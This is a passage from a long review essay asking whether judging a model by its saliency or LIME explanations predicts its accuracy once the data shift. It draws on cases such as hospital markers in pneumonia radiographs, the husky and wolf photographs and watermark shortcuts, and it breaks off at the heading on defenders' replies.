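# Does passing an explanation-based review predict how a model behaves after the data change?

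## What an explanation-based review checks and what it is asked to predict

Developers usually test a machine-learning model by counting how many cases it gets right in data held back from training. That count is a good guide as long as later data resemble the data in hand. Often they do not, and accuracy drops, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a model built in one country is used in another. An explanation-based review is a further check meant to catch some of these failures before deployment. Someone who knows the subject looks at explanations of the model's predictions, such as a heatmap over a chest radiograph or highlighted words in a document, and judges whether the model relies on evidence that experts accept.

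Researchers disagree about what passing the review shows. Some think it predicts accuracy on changed data, because a model that uses the wrong evidence ought to fail when conditions change. Others would skip the explanations and test the model on changed data directly. A third group takes a position between these, that a review can give good grounds for rejecting a model but not for approving one.

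### The steps of a review

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an early case for such reviews in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. Explanations of its predictions on individual posts showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

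An explanation-based review starts by selecting cases, since nobody can look at explanations for a hundred thousand images. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm that picks a small set of representative cases whose explanations repeat each other as little as possible. Software then computes an explanation for each case, and the reviewer compares it with what an expert would expect, either by eye or with a numerical score. The last step is deciding whether to deploy the model. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reproduced this step in a user study. 200 people looked at a model's outputs, most of them with explanations, and rated on a five-point scale, from "Definitely Not" to "Definitely", whether they would recommend the model for deployment.

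### The explanations

Most reviews use an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. Several methods can compute one.

The input gradient of a pixel is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, so it measures how far a tiny change there would move the prediction. Integrated gradients start from a blank baseline image $x'$ and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is

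$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Occlusion hides part of an image and measures how much the model's output changes, so it needs no derivatives. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) divided each radiograph into a 15 by 15 grid and blanked out one square at a time. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where each "feature map" records where a learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which produces a smooth but coarse heatmap.

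LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It cuts an image into patches (or a text into words), switches off random subsets of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and its coefficients are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each part by the change in output when that part is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

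Two other formats recur, concept scores and highlighted words. Concept scores, of which TCAV is the best known, measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, so they cover only concepts that someone thought to define. Highlighted words are the usual explanation for text. Their human counterpart is a rationale, the part of an input that a person marks as the proper evidence for the answer.

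When experts have drawn a mask around the proper evidence in an image, a program can score how well the map matches the mask. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area map and mask share divided by the total area covered by either. Before computing IoU, Viviano and colleagues reduced each map to its highest-scoring pixels, keeping as many as the mask contained. If map and mask each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the IoU is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

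### Plausibility and faithfulness

A high IoU means that the map agrees with the expert, but the model may not use what the map highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separate terms for these two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in a review means how well it matches what a person considers the right evidence. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real grounds. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

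Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness change the input instead. Researchers can erase the highlighted words and measure how far the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and measure how much confidence remains (sufficiency). Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail in some cases, and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no.

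### Shortcuts and shifts

The wrong evidence that reviewers hope to catch is usually a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the classes in that data, so testing on similar images cannot reveal which rule a model follows.

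Whether a correlation is a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that enter through sampling. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. A model can exploit either kind, but relying on the first is harder to call wrong, because habitat might be the evidence one wants for a different task.

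Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which people built and reviewed a model and the data it meets later. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) sorts the medical cases by what changes:

- In population shift, the patients differ in age, sex, diet or genetics.
- In acquisition shift, the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol differs. *RadEdit* (2023) counts markings on the image here too.
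- In prevalence shift, the disease is more or less common.
- In manifestation shift, the disease looks different in the body.
- In annotation shift, the labels follow different conventions.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines covariate shift in the strict sense, as a change in the inputs while the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Machine-learning papers often use the term more broadly.

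Prevalence shift can change a model's accuracy without changing what the model does. A model that correctly classifies 95% of diseased and 80% of healthy patients has an accuracy of 87.5% where half the patients are ill and about 81% where one in twenty is. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy is among the most common measures in the field despite this dependence on prevalence. Many medical studies instead report AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which does not change with prevalence alone. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model ranks every pair in the wrong order.

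### Three models at two hospitals

In an invented example, a small marker appears on 95% of the radiographs of diseased patients at hospital A and on 5% of those of healthy patients. At hospital B, it appears on half of all radiographs, whether or not the patient is diseased. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a pneumonia detector recognised hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan.

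One model calls a patient ill whenever the marker is present. It correctly classifies 95% of both diseased and healthy patients at hospital A, so its accuracy there is 95%, but at hospital B its accuracy is only 50%. Another model looks for the lesion and is 90% accurate at both hospitals. Testing on held-back data from A would favor the marker model by five points, even though it is forty points less accurate at B. A heatmap highlighting the marker would lead a reviewer to choose the lesion model instead, and this is the situation that advocates of review have in mind.

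Suppose that A images most of its sick patients on one scanner and most of its healthy patients on another, with the same 95-to-5 split, and that the first scanner leaves a slightly different grain in the picture. A third model picks up this grain inside the lungs. At B, the choice of scanner is unrelated to illness.

| Model relies on | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Map highlights | Likely verdict |
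|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 95% | 50% | Marker, outside the lung | Reject |
| Lesion | 90% | 90% | Lung | Pass |
| Scanner texture in the lung | 95% | 50% | Lung | Pass |

The texture-reading model passes because its heatmap highlights the right location. The heatmap doesn't show whether the model is using the lesion or the grain there. Viviano and colleagues found the same limit in explanation-guided training, which uses human rationales to steer a model towards the accepted evidence. Their methods penalised reliance on anything outside an expert's mask, but they acknowledged that the model could still rely on a confounding feature inside it. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

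The move from A to B changes $P(y \mid x)$, so it is not covariate shift in the strict sense. If two identical radiographs, one from A and one from B, show a marker and an unclear lung, disease is much more likely in the patient from A.

### Three links from a good map to accuracy elsewhere

Passing the review at hospital A predicts accuracy at hospital B only if the explanation shows what the model uses, the reviewer can tell right evidence from wrong, and a model that uses the right evidence on the reviewed cases is also accurate on hospital B's cases. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two hold.

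Faithfulness is the link that has received the most technical attention, and the results vary with the method and the task. The reviewer's role is easy to underrate. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. The model relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs, but she doesn't know that the tag matters. An explanation that highlights the tag gives a clue to a reviewer who already suspects tags. In the texture example, even a suspicious reviewer has little evidence to use.

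Even with a perfect explanation and a perfect reviewer, the evidence a model uses in the reviewed cases may not predict its accuracy on new data. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes an image classifier trained by a third party on data where the horse pictures carry a copyright tag. The buyer has only pictures without tags. On those, the model responds to the horse, the map shows the horse, and the buyer is right to approve of what the map shows. After deployment, the model classifies a cat with a copyright tag as a horse. None of the reviewed pictures could have triggered this fault. A model can also look for the lesion as it should but miss more lesions in a new population because they look different there. Conversely, a model that uses the wrong evidence can stay accurate. If hospital B used markers just as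 A does, the marker-reading model would keep its 95%.

A purely statistical forecast could, in principle, work without faithfulness. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found internal patterns that correlated with a certain behaviour on new data but did not cause it. Such a forecast relies on a regularity across many models. A reviewer who uses one heatmap to predict how a model will behave at hospital B has no such regularity to rely on, and so needs all three links.

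### Four uses of a review

People ask at least four different things of a review, and evidence for one does not carry over to the rest.

Finding a flaw is the least demanding use of an explanation-based review. A few explanations were enough for the newsgroup classifier, because one clear case of it relying on "Posting" is reason to stop and look further. Missing other flaws hardly affects the value of the ones the method finds.

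Ranking models is more demanding. A team wants the candidate that will do best after the data change, so explanation scores must be comparable across models and must order them correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that non-experts using LIME explanations could tell which of two classifiers generalised better.

Users can flag single errors after deployment, as when a doctor sees an odd explanation for one patient and sets the prediction aside. Ribeiro and colleagues call this trusting a prediction, as opposed to trusting a model. Flagging errors this way may work even when the explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would catch more errors even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

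Certifying means treating a pass as permission to deploy. It is the hardest of the four because the review must rarely miss flaws, including ones nobody has thought of. A method can be excellent at exposing markers and still be useless for certifying if models that rely on texture pass as easily as models that rely on lesions.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretation can help to fix, detect and predict failures, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "The model looks at the lung" is too loose to meet that standard, but "the model relies on the lesion, so its accuracy at B will stay near 90%" can be checked by measuring accuracy at B.

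### What a fair test needs

To check such claims in general, a study needs many models, because a single model that passes and then does well may have been lucky. The study should compute explanation scores on unshifted data, the only data a reviewer has before deployment, and then measure each model's accuracy on shifted data. One way to do this is external validation, which means testing on data from a place or source not used to build the model. The study must also compare how well the explanation scores predict that accuracy with how well in-distribution accuracy does. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-back data like the training data and takes no extra work to obtain.

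Explanation scores should be compared with in-distribution accuracy as a predictor of accuracy after the data change (shifted accuracy), because models that do well on one measure tend to do well on others. Suppose explanation scores correlate at 0.60 with shifted accuracy and at 0.70 with in-distribution accuracy, which itself correlates at 0.86 with shifted accuracy. The partial correlation between explanation scores and shifted accuracy, holding in-distribution accuracy fixed, has the numerator 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.86. That is almost zero, so the explanation scores add almost nothing to what in-distribution accuracy already predicts.

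In-distribution accuracy can predict performance on shifted data well without any review. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that, on many shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy lay close to a straight line once the axes were rescaled. For several image benchmarks, the fit explained over 99% of the variance. But in tumour detection from tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. A review can add most in settings like this, where in-distribution accuracy cannot separate the candidate models.

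Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the straight line can arise from averaging over very different kinds of case. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that many popular benchmarks never shift the harmful correlation. A test at a hospital where markers still track disease would not show which models depend on markers. In a fair test, the shortcut must no longer work on the shifted data, and the results should be available by subgroup as well as on average.

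Few studies meet all of these conditions. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) comes close, with about 100 models that answer questions about images. In-distribution accuracy alone correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on a shifted mix of questions, and the correlation was 0.861 after adding scores for plausibility and faithfulness. Li and colleagues controlled for in-distribution accuracy by training 270 small models until it was near perfect, so it could not be used to tell them apart. They then examined the models' internals on ordinary data only.

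*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) ranks 44 chest X-ray models without using explanations. Its score compares how much a model's outputs vary between radiographs of the same patient with how much they vary between patients. The score's rank correlation with AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three external datasets, and 0.31 on a fourth that covers a single condition. In-distribution AUC predicted AUC on the first three about as well, but the score also accounted for some of what in-distribution AUC missed. The score had the best average of all the source-only measures compared, one of which came from Grad-CAM maps. Computing it takes about 12 seconds per model.

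## The case for review: models that use the wrong evidence fail when conditions change

The case for explanation-based review starts from the fact that held-back test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A larger test set from the same source has the same problem.

Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which patients' ID numbers were heavily correlated with the label. Someone studying the predictions and the raw data would probably miss this, but it is easy to spot in an explanation that lists the ID number among the reasons for a diagnosis. The reviewer knows that an ID number has nothing to do with disease, and that knowledge is not in the dataset.

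In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez cite a subtler medical case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the records, because they had received better care from the start. More records from the same hospital would have confirmed the rule, but a doctor who saw that the model counted asthma in a patient's favour would have objected. If the hospital had used the model to give these patients less care, asthma would no longer have predicted lower risk.

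There is reason to expect such rules to be common, because training gives a model images and labels but doesn't specify which features make a bird a waterbird. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models then tend to learn whichever pattern is easier to pick up, or less noisy, in the training data.

A review can also take place before anyone has labelled data from the next hospital. It identifies the feature at fault, so a team can say which change would break the model and try to repair it, whereas a fall in accuracy shows only how much worse the model performs.

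Advocates differ in how much they conclude from this. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) wrote that a model relying on a spurious correlation "will likely fail" in the real world, where the correlation may be absent. This claim covers only models with bad explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues went further and called judgments based on well-chosen LIME explanations "good indicators of generalization". On that view, a favourable judgment is also evidence that a model will generalize, which is what a hospital needs if it wants to approve one.

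### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their claim on the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". They trained a second version after removing by hand many of the features that do not generalise, which lowered held-out accuracy from 94.0% to 88.6%. They then collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and tested both versions on them. The original was right on 57.3% of these pages, not much better than guessing, and the cleaned version on 69.0%, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

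The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They knew the basics of religion but had no expertise in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six documents with up to six highlighted words each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the documents were either random or representative ones picked by the selection algorithm. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better with representative documents than with random ones.

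Explanations clearly beat held-out accuracy here, but the test used only one pair of classifiers, and that pair favoured explanations. The cleaned classifier was better because the researchers had removed features that look out of place, which are the kind a layperson can spot. The judges also never had to say whether either model was good enough. The better one still got almost a third of the new pages wrong, and nobody could have worked out that error rate from the highlighted words, however sensible they looked.

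Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simulation that covered many more pairs of models. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. A simulated reviewer then chose between the two, distrusting every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation. Averaged over 800 runs, the reviewer chose correctly more often with LIME explanations of representative cases than with any alternative. Because this reviewer always recognised bad features, the simulation tested the explanations but not whether people would spot the bad features in them.

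Non-experts could also repair the worse newsgroup classifier. Ten workers marked words in its explanations that they wanted to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker. Two more rounds with new workers produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. The three workers behind each final classifier spent just under 11 minutes in total.

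### Huskies, wolves and snow

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the model mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered both questions again after seeing explanations.

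| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve people had already thought of the snow, among other guesses, because the two errors made it a plausible guess. The explanations led almost everyone to name it. The drop in trust is less clearly good news, because the same people answered twice and no group saw explanations of a sound model. The experiment therefore cannot separate distrust of this model from a general tendency to distrust a model after looking inside it. Snow is also easier to see and name than some other shortcuts that a reviewer has not been warned about.

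### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. They compared two image classifiers that both recognised horses well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image features.

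They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels so that the pixel scores $R_p$ add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The highest scores for the deep network were on the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher vector model were on a tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed, although the benchmark was widely used.

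After producing the explanation, the researchers checked it by editing pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model's prediction became much weaker, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are strong evidence that the map was faithful. They do not measure accuracy on a new set of photographs, so the researchers' statement that the model would probably miss real-world horses is a forecast. It is hard to say how much accuracy the model would lose, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag.

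The deep network, whose heatmaps for horses looked good, also relied on a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program called SpRAy that groups a whole dataset's heatmaps into clusters, so that a person can inspect a few typical maps instead of thousands. It found a cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the network relied on the padding at the image border. Software adds this padding to make pictures square, and around aeroplanes it is mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. For advocates, this is an argument for more systematic reviews, but it also means that a careful manual review had passed a model with a shortcut.

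### The hospital cases

In the best-known medical cases, models failed a test before researchers produced an explanation. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network, all in the United States. A model trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 at Indiana. One trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 at Indiana. The two drops at Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest loss.

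A third model, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs together, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new radiographs from the two combined and 0.815 on those from Indiana. It reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of its apparent skill probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

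Zech and colleagues looked for the cause only after these tests. They trained another network to identify the hospital from the radiograph, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Heatmaps for this network highlighted the corners of the image and the metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. The maps show that a pneumonia model could have used this information, but a reviewer of the pneumonia models would have been looking at different maps. Covering the corners would also have left most of the information in place. The maps divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

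The better evidence that the pneumonia models relied on which hospital a patient came from is an experiment that used no explanations. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a model on each set. Every set had the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
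|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The ranking at Indiana is the exact reverse of the ranking on familiar data. The estimates for Indiana are imprecise, so the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is large. The marker model in the invented example failed in the same way.

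*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models that researchers had rushed out to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs. The team built a model representative of those in dozens of papers and then varied it, auditing hundreds of models in all, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on held-back images from the original dataset. Their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospital systems, Healthcare in Europe reported. The team took this gap as strong evidence of confounding, and only then applied explanation methods to identify the shortcuts.

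The datasets were part of the problem. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that the usual remedies do not work when COVID-19 status is perfectly associated with a factor such as the data source. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, any visible difference between the sources will serve as a shortcut. Explanations helped DeGrave and colleagues understand the failure, and their recommendations included better training data and external validation.

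A study of COVIDx, another open collection of COVID-19 radiographs, comes closer to what a reviewer would do before deployment. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), every model had an AUC above 0.93 for every class on COVIDx test images, but all of them did much worse on outside data. Clinicians also reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps computed on the same test images. The maps often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the diffuse clouding of both lungs that is typical of the disease. One such map was for a correct diagnosis to which the model had given a probability of 0.938. The paper reports the external test first, but the maps didn't depend on it, so a reviewer with only COVIDx could have seen them and refused to approve the models.

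Later work on the same data found shortcuts that a heatmap would show less clearly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, published in 2023, used networks that were each built to respond to one kind of image property. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, that property is a possible shortcut. COVIDx had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, but three datasets compiled by medical professionals had neither. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, including the lungs, like the scanner texture in the invented example.

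### What the cases leave out

Researchers published all of these cases because something had gone wrong. Teams rarely write a paper when the heatmaps look right and the deployed model works, or when the heatmaps look wrong but the model still works well at the next hospital. The published cases therefore show that bad explanations and failed tests can occur together, but not how often they do. Researchers who already know that a model failed also have a reason to keep looking at its heatmaps until they find something to blame, while a reviewer before deployment has to judge the same heatmaps without knowing whether the model will fail.

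These cases also don't show that medical models usually fail at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies from 2022 to 2025, lists several small losses in performance. The AUC of a chest CT model fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on external data, and that of a commercial prostate cancer system fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Six studies is a small sample, and, like the earlier cases, they were selected for publication. Still, if many models perform nearly as well on new data, an explanation-based review that objects to every odd-looking heatmap will reject many sound models. The cases above can't be used to estimate how many, because the suspected model was bad in each of them.

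### Right for the right reasons

If relying on the wrong evidence causes failure, making a model rely on the right evidence should prevent it. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They argued that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, forcing the explanations to agree with expert knowledge should bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. The argument depends on the explanations being faithful, because a model could otherwise learn to produce better-looking explanations while behaving as before.

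They call a model "right for the right reasons" when the rules it has learned both conform to experts' knowledge and generalise well. Such a model does well on new data by definition. The testable hypothesis is the narrower one that penalising misplaced explanations during training raises accuracy once the shortcut stops working.

Most explanation-guided training follows the same pattern. To the usual loss, which measures wrong answers, it adds a weight times a penalty on misplaced attribution:

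$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d} \big(A_{nd}\,E_{nd}(\theta)\big)^2 .$$

Here $E_{nd}$ is the attribution score of input feature $d$ (a pixel, for instance) in example $n$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where an expert has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ penalizes the model more for responding to the marked features. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes as the score, and added a standard penalty on large weights. They penalized large gradients on irrelevant features but did not reward them on relevant ones, because a good model's gradients can be small even on relevant features when it is confident.

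$\lambda$ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it scores higher. Ross and colleagues recommended raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are of similar size. If $\lambda$ is much higher than that, the model stops learning the task.

The paper's main demonstration used Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each image has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. The same network got 96% of the test images right when it was trained and tested on digits without squares. With the squares masked and the penalty switched on, accuracy on the test images with random shades rose to that level.

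A second dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to medical measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris columns from the test data. When training penalized use of those columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. Input gradients revealed the reliance on iris features, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data, so a reviewer who had only the LIME explanation would have passed the model.

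The hypothesis held in these tests, but both shortcuts were artificial and the researchers knew exactly where they were. Trials with real rationales on radiographs, photographs and text are a harder test, because experts mark the evidence imprecisely and nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when no such masks exist. It trains one model, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the features the first used most, and repeats. An expert then compares the models' explanations and picks the model with the best reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the baseline accuracy, though by the last repetition some models had begun to use the grey squares again. The method still depends on a review by someone who can tell good reasons from bad.

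### Who asks for explanations

Current guidance in health care gives explanations a more modest role than these advocates do. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in the *BMJ* in 2025, makes explainability one of six principles for trustworthy medical AI. It recommends that developers work out with the intended users whether they need explanations and what kind. Developers should then check that the explanations are correct and study how they affect users, including whether they make them too confident. Under a separate principle, universality, the guideline also recommends testing on external datasets or at several sites.

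The EU AI Act of 2024 focuses mostly on people who use a system or are subject to its decisions. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not prescribe heatmaps or any other explanation method. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness separately, and the Act does not treat a convincing explanation as proof of either.

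## The case for testing on changed data instead of reading explanations

To find out how accurate a model will be at hospital B, a reviewer can run it on patients from hospital B and count the errors, without having to trust a heatmap or recognise a shortcut. In the invented example, accuracy drops to 50% for both the marker model and the scanner-texture model, so this test would reveal both failures, although only the marker model has a suspicious map. Critics conclude that explanation-based review is a poor substitute for such a test. Some add that it does harm, because a sensible-looking map can make people trust a model more than its accuracy warrants.

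### Where the model looked and what it found there

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this case for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. The scanner-texture model passes its review for this reason. People fill in the missing information charitably, usually by assuming that the model relied on what a doctor would have seen there. Ghassemi and colleagues considered careful validation a better safeguard.

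Even defenders of explanations accept much of this for images. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a single pixel has no meaning of its own. When a map highlights something kidney-shaped, nobody can tell whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to a spurious pattern in the same spot. They also report that Ghassemi and her co-authors objected mainly to explanations of individual predictions, and agreed that explanations can help in studying a model in aggregate. A review before deployment uses maps of individual cases to judge the whole model, so it falls between the two. Collecting more maps helps only if some of them show something suspicious, such as a marker.

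*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* describes research by Ghassemi suggesting that physicians may over-trust more transparent tools and make more errors as a result.

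Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared maps and tests on models whose training they controlled. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the last on none. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three, with these AUCs:

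| Training data | Tested where the watermark tracks dogs | Tested where it is on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark tracks dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks that had learned the shortcut scored highest on data like their training data but lost 0.13 once the watermark stopped tracking the class, so testing on changed data identified them easily. Five attribution methods failed to identify them because their maps highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether a test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while the kind of training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attribution scores, so signed maps might separate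 the networks somewhat better.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' strongest evidence about the horse photographs came from editing the source tag, which was a small test on changed data.

### What defenders of explanations reply

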